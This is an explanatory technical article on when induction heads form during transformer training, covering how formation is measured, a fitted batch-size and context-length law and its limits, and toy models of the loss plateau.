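# What determines when induction heads form during transformer training

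## What is an induction head, and how is its formation dated?

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network used in current language models. It continues repeated sequences of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If token B came after token A earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, the head raises the probability that B comes next. This works for any A and B, including pairs that never appeared next to each other in the training data, so the head does not rely on memorised word pairs.

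Researchers at the AI company Anthropic first described induction heads in very small models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then argued that these heads may account for most in-context learning in language models, meaning the use of information in the input to improve predictions without changing the weights. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mostly correlational for large ones. Models show almost no sign of induction heads at first, then form them within a short period early in training. The timing depends on the training set-up. Studying what determines it requires a fairly precise definition of an induction head and a criterion for when one has formed.

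### The circuit

A transformer keeps one vector for each position in its input. The vector starts as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer takes it as input and adds to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher predicted probability of coming next.

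Attention heads, several to a layer, move information from one position to another. At each position $i$ a head computes a query vector $q_i$, and at each position $j$ a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights for each $i$ sum to 1, and positions to the right of $i$ get none. The head then adds the weighted average of the values, after a linear map, to the stream at position $i$.

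In the sequence A B C A, a first-layer head called the previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity into the current position's residual stream. The stream at position 2 then contains both the current token, B, and the previous token, A. Likewise, position 3 contains C and the previous token B, and position 4 contains A and the previous token C. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at position 4 from the current token, A, and its keys from the previous-token entries. Only position 2 matches, so the head attends there and copies that position's current token, which raises the logit of B. The two heads together form the induction circuit.

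Olsson and colleagues explain that a single ordinary layer can't easily do this. A head computes its attention score from the contents of two positions, and without an earlier layer, position 2 contains B but no information about A.

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) writes the circuit out with explicit matrices. Each vector has three slots, for the current token, the previous token and the output. The first layer fills the second slot. The second layer gives a score of $c$ to every position whose second slot matches the current token and 0 to all others, then copies the tokens it attends to into the third slot. On the sequence A B C A, if the first layer already works perfectly, the attention to position 2 is $e^c/(e^c+3)$. This is 0.25 at $c=0$, where the head spreads its attention evenly, and 0.98 at $c=5$. The circuit can therefore be partly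 formed, because its strength depends on continuous quantities that training has to increase. Why they increase so suddenly is a separate problem.

Real heads follow this construction only approximately. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested it on two-layer attention-only models in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published alongside their paper. He replaced each head's attention pattern with an idealised one and compared the change in loss (the penalty for giving the right token a low probability) with the change from deleting the head. For the previous-token head, exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, a simple match-the-last-token rule recovered about 65%, and matching on the last two tokens added another 10 percentage points.

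Induction heads can also work in more than one way. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the token one place after it. Partly because models with many layers are hard to reverse-engineer, Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Whatever its mechanism, the head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one and raise that token's logit.

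A network usually forms several induction heads. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer network with eight heads per layer on a small matching task. The strongest second-layer head could solve the task alone with 98% accuracy, but deleting it lowered the full network's accuracy by only about one percentage point because the weaker heads compensated. They also found three previous-token heads, connected many-to-many with the induction heads. In practice, "the" induction head of a model is the highest-scoring head in a group, and a formation date based on the highest score is the date for that head.

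### Measures of formation

The standard measure is the prefix-matching score. The experimenter feeds the model a sequence of $n$ random tokens twice over and averages, across the second copy, the attention that a head pays to the right place:

$$\mathrm{PS}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha^{(h)}_{i,\,i-n+1}.$$

With $n=50$, the token at position 60 first appeared at position 10, so the head should attend to position 11. The tokens are random because in ordinary text a head could score well by attending to words that merely sound plausible. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) uses this form with $n=50$, or half the context length (the number of tokens the model processes at once) if the context is shorter than 100 tokens. Olsson and colleagues use 25 random tokens repeated four times, so the two sets of scores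 are not strictly interchangeable.

A head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014 at $n=50$, so a score near 0.3 is clearly above chance. A high score is weaker evidence in very short contexts, where even a random head gives each token a large share of its attention. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that a head needs a score of 0.72 at a context length of 4, 0.35 at 8 and 0.16 at 16 to be better than chance at the 1% level.

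An induction head must also copy B after attending to it, and logit attribution measures this copying. The method converts the head's output directly into logits, ignores the tokens whose logits the head lowers, and compares how much the head raises the correct token's logit with how much it raises the logits of other tokens in the sample. It does not measure the head's effects through later layers.

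Two further measures use the whole model's predictions. Recall accuracy is the share of positions in the second copy at which the model's top prediction is the right token. Mean rank is the right token's average position in the vocabulary when sorted by predicted probability.

Aoyama and colleagues plot all four for a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters. They change abruptly at around the same time, but accuracy changes last because it only counts predictions that rank the right token first. In a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, B can climb from last place to second, greatly improving the mean rank, while accuracy stays at zero. At a batch size of 512 (the number of sequences that the model processes before each change to its weights), the model seems never to learn to recall if judged by accuracy, but its mean rank shows the usual sudden improvement.

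The lag can be large. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a separate equation for the formation time under each measure. For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 128, the settings of the plotted model, those equations give roughly 9,000 updates (optimizer steps that adjust the weights) by mean rank, 10,400 by prefix matching, 12,200 by logit attribution and 48,000 by accuracy. The first three are probably too close together to put in order. But two studies of the same training run could disagree more than fourfold about when its induction heads formed if one used accuracy and the other used prefix matching.

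Two older indicators can be measured without examining the heads. One is the in-context learning score, which compares the average loss on the 50th token of a text with the average loss on the 500th. Olsson and colleagues subtract in both directions; when the 500th-token loss is subtracted from the 50th, a higher score means that the model gains more from the extra context. The score stays below 0.15 nats before the heads form and settles at about 0.4 afterwards. (A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms, and a gain of 0.4 nats multiplies the probability of the right token by about 1.5.) The score is a proxy because, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, other mechanisms that need two layers working together could appear in the same period and add to it.

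The last indicator is a bump in the training loss, a period when the loss falls faster than it does just before or after. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, this is the only stretch where the loss curve stops flattening steadily. The overall loss does not rise during the bump, but the loss on particular tokens can. On the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, their model got much better at completing "Dursleys", which recurs, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice before.

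### From a curve to a date

Each of these measures gives a curve over training, and researchers use at least three rules to pick the point on it that counts as the formation date. Aoyama and colleagues fit three straight segments to the prefix-matching curve, covering the plateau where the score barely changes, the rise, and the levelling-off. They take the first knot, where the plateau meets the rise. Other studies take the first point where the score crosses a fixed threshold, or the point where it climbs most steeply.

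The first knot comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "begins to form". The steepest point lies somewhere inside the rise, and a threshold date depends on how fast the score climbs as well as on when it starts. Suppose two runs leave the plateau at update 1,000, and the score rises by 0.8 over the next 400 updates in one and over the next 4,000 in the other. The first knot gives the same date for both runs, but a threshold of 0.4 dates the first to update 1,200 and the second to update 3,000. A reader who saw only the threshold dates would wrongly conclude that something had delayed the onset in the second run.

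The spacing of saved snapshots also limits how precisely formation can be dated. Olsson and colleagues saved only 14 or 15 snapshots of their large models, each at twice the step number of the one before, so if a head is absent in one snapshot and present in the next, its formation date is uncertain by up to a factor of two. Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 snapshots per model, every million tokens early on and every 100 million towards the end.

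The start of induction head formation can be dated in updates or in tokens. One update processes batch size times context length tokens, so comparing runs in the two units can give opposite results. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with a context length of 1,024 at several batch sizes. With 16 sequences per batch, the heads began to form after about 3,200 updates, or some 53 million tokens, on average over three runs. With 512, they began to form after about 810 updates, or about 430 million tokens. With the larger batch, formation therefore began after fewer updates but about eight times as many tokens.

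Both statements are true, and neither unit is the correct one. Updates measure how many times the weights have changed, and tokens measure how much data was used to change them. A study that reports earlier formation doesn't necessarily contradict one that reports later formation, because the two may use different units. Published dates for language models range from about 64 million tokens to several billion, and part of that spread comes from differences in batch size, context length and the criterion for formation.

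### Whether, when and how strongly

Much of the apparent disagreement about induction heads comes from conflating three questions: whether the heads form at all, when they start to form, and how fast and how far they grow afterwards. Aoyama and colleagues separate the last two. They say a change in the training set-up has a *shifting* effect if it moves the first knot and a *slanting* effect if it changes the slope of the rise after that knot. In their experiments, batch size shifts the curve but has no consistent effect on its slope, the share of text passages with repeated word pairs mainly changes the slope, and context length does both.

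It can be hard to determine whether induction heads form, because a negative result applies only to the length of the training run and different measures can disagree. When Aoyama and colleagues report no induction heads at context lengths of 16 and below, they mean that none formed within a billion tokens. In one of their artificial languages, the source drew each token independently, and the experimenters then forced a great deal of repetition into the samples. Models trained on this data had low prefix-matching scores but high logit attribution and recall accuracy. By the usual criterion, these models have no induction heads, yet they complete repeated sequences. Aoyama and colleagues don't explain this result but suggest that another mechanism may be responsible.

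If a head is scored only at the end of training, a low score may mean that it never formed, that it formed late, or that it formed on time but grew slowly. The artificial-language experiments just mentioned report only final scores. These are evidence on whether heads form, as Aoyama and colleagues stress, and should not be used to infer when they form.

### Three small tasks

Language models are expensive to train and their training data are hard to control, so much of the work on when induction heads form uses toy problems, with three recurring designs.

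In in-context classification, the network receives a series of item-label pairs and then a query item, whose label it must predict. The items are images or random vectors, each belonging to one of $K$ classes, and context length here means the number of pairs. In a bursty sequence, the query's class appears $B$ times among the pairs, so the network can copy the label from the context; $B$ is called the burstiness. In the other sequences, the experimenter draws the classes independently, so when there are many classes the context usually doesn't help. The experimenter can also vary the share of bursty sequences and the Zipf exponent $a$, which makes the frequency of the class of rank $r$ proportional to $r^{-a}$. At $a=0$ all classes are equally common, and as $a$ grows a few of them dominate, much as a few words dominate in natural language.

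If each class keeps the same label throughout training, the network can succeed either by copying the label from the context or by storing the association between class and label in its weights, which is called in-weight learning. The two compete, and many of the results on data depend on which is easier to acquire. Singh and colleagues rule out in-weight learning by picking new labels for every sequence, so that only copying works. Each context contains two item-label pairs. The items are handwritten characters from 50 classes, with one example per class, and there are five labels. A fifth of the label pairs are held back for testing, which leaves 50 × 49 × 2 × 16 = 78,400 different training sequences. A network that has learned to choose between the two labels in the context, but not which of them belongs to the query, gets 50% right, compared with 20% for guessing among all five. Their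 networks stall at 50% before the heads form. They measure induction strength, which is the attention from the query to the correct label minus the attention to the wrong one.

Associative recall is a simpler version of the same idea. The context lists pairs of tokens, each a key and a value, and ends with one of the keys. The network must produce that key's value. The pairings change from sequence to sequence, so the network has to get the answer from the context. The experimenter can vary the number of pairs, the number of distinct tokens and the amount of repetition. Adding pairs increases the number of wrong candidates and the distance back to the right one. Aoyama and colleagues also call their accuracy measure associative recall, but they apply it to models trained on ordinary text rather than models trained only on this toy task.

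The third design has no single right answer. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Edelman and colleagues draw a new table of probabilities for every training sequence, which makes memorising any one table useless, and the network has to estimate the probabilities from the symbols that it has seen so far. With $k$ symbols and all tables equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the probability that $j$ comes after $i$ is

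$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k},$$

where $N_i$ counts the transitions out of $i$ so far and $c_{ij}$ counts those that led to $j$. If symbol 2 has occurred seven times in a chain with three symbols, and symbol 1 came next on four of those occasions, the estimate is 5/10.

To get near this, the network needs what Edelman and colleagues call a statistical induction head, which attends to every token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and so adds up the evidence instead of copying one case. Experimenters can vary the number of symbols (mostly two or three in their experiments), the distribution from which the tables come, the sequence length, and the number of preceding symbols on which the next one depends. A simpler strategy ignores order and predicts each symbol in proportion to how often it has occurred so far, which is wrong but better than nothing. One can follow training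 by measuring how far the network's predictions are from those of each strategy.

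## When do induction heads form in language models, and can the moment be computed beforehand?

Published estimates of when induction heads form in language models differ widely, and the most cited source gives two. Olsson and colleagues place formation at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens in their main argument, but in their detailed model descriptions they give about 1 to 3 billion for the small models, which have up to six layers. Later papers can correctly quote either range, although the two overlap only between 2.5 and 3 billion tokens.

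Aoyama and colleagues quote the lower range and contrast it with the 64 million to 2 billion tokens reported in an earlier paper by two of them, *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025). The earliest formation point in that paper is about a fifteenth of the earliest from Olsson and colleagues. Aoyama and Wilcox took the first point where a score crosses a threshold, while Olsson and colleagues chose their window from the slope of the in-context learning score. Differences in training set-up probably matter more than this difference in criteria. Olsson and colleagues trained all their small models with a context length of 8,192 and about a million tokens per update, and their large models started at the same number of tokens per update. Aoyama and Wilcox trained models at different batch sizes and found different formation points. So the narrow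 window describes one way of training, and there is no reason to expect it under others.

If the point at which induction heads form depends on the training settings, it may be possible to calculate it before training starts. Aoyama and colleagues tried this using batch size and context length in a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

### The batch-context law

They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on a single pass through a billion tokens of English web text. Most runs used a model with two layers and 50 million parameters. In one series they held the context length at 1,024 and varied the batch size from 4 to 512. In another they held the batch size at 16 and varied the context length from 4 to 2,048. They also trained models with 125 million and 350 million parameters at seven settings each.

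Aoyama and colleagues left out the three context lengths at which no heads formed, leaving 15 of the small model's 18 runs. They also had the 14 larger models and six models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from the public Pythia family of language models, for a total of 35 formation dates. Each date is the first knot of the prefix-matching curve.

In both series the order was perfect. Every increase in batch size or context length brought formation after fewer updates. Aoyama and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the logarithms by ordinary least squares:

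$$\ln U = 13.26 - 0.37 \ln B - 0.62 \ln C,$$

where $U$ is the number of updates before formation, $B$ the batch size and $C$ the context length. (In this section $B$ is always the batch size, not the burstiness of the small classification tasks.) They had also tried model size as a predictor and dropped it because it had no detectable effect. Without the logarithms, the law is

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

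The constant $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000. Aoyama and colleagues call the product $U B^{0.37} C^{0.62}$ the number of token-weighted updates, and by their law every run forms its heads after the same number of these. The number of tokens before formation is $N = UBC$, so the law in tokens is

$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates before induction heads form by 23%, according to the first equation, but raises the number of tokens by 55%, according to the second. Doubling the context length cuts the updates by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%.

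For the runs in the fit, the law predicts that induction heads form after about 12 million tokens with batches of 16 sequences of 32 tokens, and after about 820 million tokens in the Pythia models. Batch size and context length alone produce this nearly seventyfold range, so the scatter in published token counts is roughly what we should expect when groups train differently.

### Why a larger batch takes fewer updates but more tokens

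Each update moves the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss on the current batch. This direction, the gradient, is an estimate because the batch is only a small sample of the training text. With few sequences, the estimate is noisy because it depends heavily on which texts were drawn, and successive updates partly cancel. Doubling the number of sequences halves the variance of the noise, so each update makes more progress and the model needs fewer updates.

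Doubling the batch size usually doesn't halve the number of updates needed to form induction heads, because part of each update is already useful with the smaller batch and averaging only removes noise from the rest. If each token contributed the same amount of progress however the tokens were grouped, doubling the batch would halve the number of updates. The batch exponent would then be 1, and heads would form after a fixed number of tokens. If the gradient were already so accurate that extra sequences added nothing, the exponent would be 0, and heads would form after a fixed number of updates. The fitted exponent is 0.37, so the number of updates and the number of tokens before heads form both vary with batch size.

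Aoyama and colleagues explain their law along these lines, as a trade-off between the number of updates and the quality of each. They did not measure gradient noise, so they inferred this explanation from the shape of the result.

The number of tokens per update does not fully explain when induction heads form. If it did, batch size and context length would have the same exponent, but the 95% confidence interval is 0.29 to 0.45 for batch size and 0.47 to 0.76 for context length. Under the law, halving the batch size and doubling the context length leaves the tokens per update unchanged but cuts the number of updates before induction heads form by 16%. This is probably because longer stretches of text contain more repeated word pairs.

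### A worked case

Pythia's developers trained the models with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per batch, about 2.1 million tokens per update. The law gives

$$\ln U = 13.26 - 0.37(6.93) - 0.62(7.62) \approx 5.97,$$

so $U$ is about 390 updates, and $N$ about 0.8 billion tokens.

Pythia's public snapshots come at updates 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at 1,000 and every 1,000 after that. The law predicts that induction heads form at a point between the snapshots at 256 updates (0.54 billion tokens) and 512 updates (1.07 billion). A prefix-matching score that was still flat at 256 and clearly higher at 512 would be consistent with the law, but equally consistent with formation at 300 or 480 updates. Pythia's snapshots can therefore confirm the law only to within a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

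The six models also share one batch size and one context length. Comparing them tests whether model size matters, but for the two exponents they count as only one setting, far from all the others.

Few public models can be used for even this coarse a check. OLMo, another open family, has its first snapshot at 1,000 updates, after 4 billion tokens. For a batch with about as many tokens per update (2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens), the law gives roughly 300 updates, so the heads would have formed well before the first snapshot. The law is already useful for planning when to start saving snapshots, because someone who wants to watch induction heads form needs to know only approximately when that will happen.

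### How good is the fit?

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of training tokens at which induction heads form. This is less impressive than it looks, because both numbers include the batch size $B$ and the context length $C$ as factors. Since $N = UBC$, where $U$ is the number of updates, any formula that multiplies by $BC$ will correlate with the observed token count $N$ to some extent, even if its estimate of $U$ is poor.

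The number of updates before induction heads form varies 25-fold across six settings that Aoyama and colleagues trained with three random seeds each. A rule that assumed the same number of updates for every run would therefore be badly wrong. Yet that rule implies that the token count is proportional to $BC$, and the correlation between $\ln N$ and $\ln BC$ over the six settings is 0.98 (arithmetic from the published means). A correlation of 0.986 in tokens is therefore weak evidence for the particular exponents in the law. Correlation also ignores constant factors, so a formula that always predicted twice the observed token count could still have a correlation of 1.

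Predicting the number of updates for runs left out of the fit is a better test of the law. Aoyama and colleagues split the 35 models into five groups, fitted the law to four groups at a time and predicted the fifth. The held-out $R^2$, the share of the variation the predictions account for, ranges from 0.77 to 0.93 and averages 0.85. Given the spread of dates in these experiments, an $R^2$ of 0.85 means the predictions are typically off by a factor of about 1.5. Results are similar when logit attribution defines the date, but when mean rank defines it, the $R^2$ for the worst group falls to 0.59.

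This test is still somewhat easy, because when the fifth group contains a Pythia model, the other four usually contain several more with the same batch size and context length. A harder test would leave out a whole region of settings, such as all batch sizes above 128, and predict it from the rest. Aoyama and colleagues also say the law holds over five orders of magnitude in tokens per update, but their range of 500 to 2 million is a factor of about 4,000, or 3.6 orders of magnitude.

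The six repeated settings show where the errors are. Aoyama and colleagues list mean values between 2.9 and 4.3, which make sense only as base-10 logarithms of the number of updates. The table converts them to updates and tokens and compares them with the law.

| Batch size | Context length | Observed updates | Observed tokens | Updates by the law | Observed ÷ law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 million | 15,600 | 1.30 |
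| 16 | 256 | 6,730 | 28 million | 6,610 | 1.02 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,210 | 53 million | 2,800 | 1.15 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,870 | 94 million | 1,820 | 1.58 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127 million | 1,300 | 0.75 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 426 million | 780 | 1.05 |

Seeds at the same setting differ much less than this, so most of the error comes from the form of the law. The law does well for an equation with three fitted numbers, since formation times vary 25-fold and its worst error here is under 60%. But the errors follow a pattern, which suggests that a single power of $B$ and a single power of $C$ are not quite the right form.

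### The exponents are not constant

If the law were exact, the exponent between any two settings that differ only in batch size would be 0.37, and between any two that differ only in context length it would be 0.62. The means in the table allow a direct calculation. For batch sizes $B_1$ and $B_2$ at the same context length, the local exponent is

$$\frac{\ln(U_2/U_1)}{\ln(B_2/B_1)}.$$

The local exponent is $\ln(970/3210)/\ln 8$, or about −0.58, from 16 to 128 sequences, but only about −0.13 from 128 to 512. For context length, it is −0.80 from 64 to 256 tokens, −0.53 from 256 to 1,024 and −0.16 from 1,024 to 2,048. These exponents are calculated from the published means, and Aoyama and colleagues do not report them.

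The effects of context length and batch size both seem to weaken as those settings grow. The law's exponents average over a curve that starts steep and flattens, so they can be misleading about a particular change. For a run with 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, the law implies that doubling the context reduces the updates needed by 35%, while doubling the batch reduces them by 23%. The local exponents reverse the order, giving reductions of about 11% for the context and 33% for the batch.

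The averages also depend on which runs are included in the fit. When Aoyama and colleagues refitted the law to the six repeated settings alone, the batch exponent was −0.47, outside the 95% interval from the full set of 35. The context exponent was −0.59, close to the original.

The flattening may be an artifact of the spacing between snapshots. Late in training the snapshots are 100 million tokens apart, which affects the large batches most. At a batch size of 128, the heads formed between the snapshots at 100 and 200 million tokens, or between 763 and 1,526 updates. The estimate of 970 updates comes from fitting straight segments through these widely spaced points. If the heads actually formed near the end of that interval, the batch exponent would be about −0.36 from 16 to 128 and −0.45 from 128 to 512, with no flattening at all. Agreement between the three seeds doesn't rule this out,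 because their snapshots were taken at the same points and all three runs would share the same error.

There is stronger evidence that the effect of context length weakens as contexts get longer. The runs at batch size 16 form their heads earlier in training, when the snapshots are closer together. Even if each formation date is known only to fall between two consecutive snapshots, the exponent is at least 0.7 in magnitude from 64 to 256 tokens and at most about 0.4 from 1,024 to 2,048.

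The effect may reverse at still longer contexts. Aoyama and colleagues trained another series of models at a batch size of 128, with context lengths from 64 to 4,096, and the models with the longest contexts seem to form induction heads later again, even when time is measured in updates. They suggest that more tokens and more repetition eventually stop helping, while the right earlier token becomes harder to find among more candidates, and that this difficulty dominates in some small models. They call this only a plausible account and are not sure that the reversal is systematic. If they are right, the law describes only context lengths where the benefits are still growing.

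Most of the data come from two series, one that varies batch size at a single context length and one that varies context length at a single batch size. The law multiplies the two effects, which assumes that doubling the batch size helps by the same proportion at a context length of 64 as at 2,048. The two series cannot test that assumption because neither varies both together. A grid of batch sizes and context lengths could test it, but Aoyama and colleagues decided against one because of the cost.

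### The learning rate

The size of each step depends on the learning rate, which multiplies the gradient. Aoyama and colleagues trained every model with the same peak learning rate, 0.0005. When induction heads form very likely depends on this rate, since smaller steps should need more updates to cover the same distance. The constant in the law reflects that peak rate, and someone who trains with a different one has no way to correct the prediction.

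The learning rate also changes during a run, rising over the first 1% of updates (warm-up) and then falling along a cosine curve. Because every run lasted a billion tokens, warm-up always took 10 million tokens, but in the repeated settings the heads formed after anywhere from about 20 million to over 400 million tokens. With batches of 16 sequences of 64 tokens, warm-up took almost half of the time before formation. With batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, it took 19 of the 810 updates before formation, and the heads formed 43% of the way through the run, when the learning rate had already dropped to about 62% of its peak (assuming the curve ends at zero).

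The schedule therefore slowed both ends of the range, for different reasons. A crude correction is to count each update in proportion to its learning rate. This changes the batch exponent from −0.58 to −0.55 between 16 and 128 sequences, and from −0.13 to −0.20 between 128 and 512. It changes the context exponent between 64 and 256 tokens from −0.80 to −0.74. If this correction is right, the schedule distorts the exponents a little and accounts for only a small part of the flattening. However, progress on the plateau may not be proportional to the learning rate.

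Warm-up can matter much more in other people's runs, such as those of the small models trained by Olsson and colleagues. These models used 8,192-token contexts and roughly a million tokens per update, which corresponds to a batch of 128 sequences. The context is four times as long as any in the fit, but extrapolating the law to that length gives about 360 updates, or 0.37 billion tokens. The observed window of 1 to 3 billion tokens starts at nearly three times that token count.

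Olsson and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, so at 0.37 billion tokens it had reached only a quarter of its peak. If each update is again weighted by its learning rate, a run with a linear warm-up of that length needs about 1,010 updates to make as much progress as 360 at the full rate. This moves the prediction to 1.06 billion tokens, just inside the observed window. The agreement may be partly luck, because the calculation assumes the same peak learning rate in both studies and applies the law to an untested context length. Still, the calculation shows that a long warm-up could explain most of the discrepancy.

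Olsson and colleagues argue that no scheduled change triggers the formation of induction heads, and they are probably right. They reduced weight decay, a constant pull of the weights towards zero, only at around 5 billion tokens, well after the period when the small models form these heads. But they also note that learning-rate warm-up continues into that period. A schedule can delay the heads without triggering them, so predicting when they form requires accounting for that delay.

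All the GPT-2 runs also used the same web text, whereas Pythia's developers used the Pile, a more varied collection. Aoyama and colleagues measured both with GPT-2's tokenizer and found that, in stretches of 2,048 tokens, a recurring token is followed by the same token as before more than three times as often in the Pile as in the web text. Pythia still fits the law reasonably well, which agrees with their separate finding that repetition mostly affects how fast the heads grow once they have started. But the corpus, tokenizer, training schedule and batch size all changed together, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the corpus.

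### Critical batch size

Aoyama and colleagues notice that formation hardly moves once the batch exceeds 128 sequences. They connect this with the critical batch size, an idea that McCandlish and colleagues put forward in 2018: beyond a certain size, a larger batch improves the gradient so little that the extra computation is mostly wasted. In its simplest version, the number of updates needed to reach a given point in training is

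$$U = U_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_c}{B}\right),$$

where $B_c$ is the critical batch size. When $B$ is much smaller than $B_c$, doubling the batch nearly halves the updates. When $B$ is much larger, $U$ stays close to the floor $U_{\min}$ whatever the batch size. The local exponent is $-B_c/(B+B_c)$, which moves smoothly from −1 to 0, so this formula predicts the kind of flattening that the seed averages show.

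The means at a context length of 1,024 give two estimates of the critical batch size $B_c$: about 63 sequences from the drop from 3,210 to 970 updates, and about 35 from the drop from 970 to 810. The estimates would match if the formula were exact, but they are reasonably close given how poorly the snapshots resolve when the heads form at 128 sequences. This calculation uses only three settings, and Aoyama and colleagues did not fit such a formula, so at best it makes their suggestion plausible.

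The two formulas are hard to tell apart within the range of the experiments, but the choice matters for extrapolation because a power law sets no floor on the number of updates. At a batch size of 4,096 and a context length of 1,024, Aoyama and colleagues' power law gives about 360 updates, while the formula with a floor gives roughly 700, and the gap widens as the batch grows. Pythia's batch of 1,024 ought to help decide between them, but its context length and training set-up differ from those of the smaller runs, and its snapshots are far apart around the time the heads should form.

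### Does earlier formation give a better model?

Aoyama and colleagues also compared when induction heads formed with the model's final validation loss. They evaluated every model on 64-token pieces of the validation text so that models trained on short contexts would not be at a disadvantage.

At a context length of 1,024, raising the batch size from 4 to 64 made induction heads form after fewer updates and lowered the final loss. Beyond 64, the final loss rose again, although the heads did not form later. The final loss followed a similar V shape when context length varied at a batch size of 128. Aoyama and colleagues conclude that earlier formation helps only up to a point, and that predicting when the heads form could help in choosing training settings.

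That conclusion needs some care because the experiments changed the batch size, which separately affects when induction heads form and the final loss. Each run used a billion tokens, so a larger batch meant fewer updates, from about 244,000 at a batch size of 4 to 15,000 at 64 and 1,900 at 512. A model may be undertrained after 1,900 updates, regardless of when its induction heads formed. The fixed learning rate could also produce a V shape by itself, since a rate that suits a batch of 64 may be too high for a batch of 4 and too low for 512. Finally, larger batches led to earlier formation when measured in updates but later formation when measured in tokens, so the same data could be described as later formation going with a lower loss, up to a point.

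The way they measured the loss weakens the link further. In 64-token pieces of their web text, only about 1.2% of tokens complete a word pair that has already occurred in the piece, against about 6% in 1,024-token pieces (calculated from their repetition statistics). Even excellent induction heads would therefore lower the loss very little on such a test. Testing whether the date itself matters would require changing when the heads form while keeping the batch size and the number of updates fixed, and then measuring the loss on long texts. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether models whose heads form early end up different from the others.

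## Why does training stall before the head forms suddenly?

The batch-context law predicts how long the plateau lasts but doesn't explain why there is one. Networks usually improve fastest at the start of training, but here the loss stalls for a long time and then drops suddenly. Most theoretical work on induction heads attributes this to the way the parts of the circuit multiply together. A previous-token head lowers the loss only if a later head uses the information it copies, and the later head has nothing to match until that information is there. While every part is weak, improving one of them barely changes the model's predictions, so its gradient is close to zero. Progress in one part increases the gradients on the others, and eventually they all speed up together.

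### Parts that multiply

A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model has to make the product of $n$ numbers equal to 1, its loss is half the squared error, and every number starts at 0.01. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, numbers that start equal stay equal, and each grows according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^{n-1}(1-x^n).$$

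With one number, growth is fastest at the start and the product reaches one half at time 0.7. It reaches one half at time 4.6 with two numbers and at time 99 with three. After nine-tenths of that time, the product of three numbers is still below 0.001, even though the numbers have been growing throughout. Starting values also matter much more with three numbers. Halving them to 0.005 doubles the time to reach one half, whereas with two numbers it adds only 0.7.

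Singh and colleagues study the same effect with three vectors instead of three numbers, extending an earlier toy model by Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris. They prove that the point where all three vectors are zero is a saddle, a flat point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Near this point, the loss changes with the cube of the distance from it, rather than the square as it would with two vectors, so the slope is smaller and training takes longer to move away from it.

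The waiting times in this example are not predictions for real networks. A real circuit has many parameters, which start at different values. Many networks also train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each gradient by its recent size, so a small gradient doesn't necessarily mean a small step.

### Reddy's minimal model

In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Reddy (2024) looked for this kind of mechanism in a working network. The network had two attention layers of one head each, followed by a three-layer classifier. He trained it on in-context classification, with $N=8$ item-label pairs per context and $L=32$ possible labels. To study how the induction head forms, he included many sequences whose items came from new classes with random labels, so the network had to use the context.

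Accuracy on such sequences first rises slowly and then jumps to nearly 100%. Reddy tracked four progress measures through training. During the slow phase, the network increasingly predicts one of the eight labels in the context, and the query pays more attention to labels in general. Picking one of those eight at random raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. The other two measures, the first layer's attention to the previous token and the query's attention to the correct label, rise at the jump. The curves have almost the same shape for all six random seeds, but Reddy aligned them at the moment when accuracy crossed 50%, so they don't show whether the transition happens at the same time in each run.

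He then replaced the two attention layers with three trainable numbers and kept the classifier. One number sets how strongly each token attends to the one before it. Another sets how strongly the query attends to positions whose copied item matches the query's own item. The third sets how much extra attention labels get, whether or not they match. This reduced network makes the same abrupt transition, but somewhat sooner than the full network.

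The network doesn't have to learn to look at labels in general before it can find the right one, although the slow phase suggested that it might. When Reddy fixed the third number at zero, which prevents the query from favouring labels in general, the jump still happened in the same way. The two remaining numbers describe only an induction circuit.

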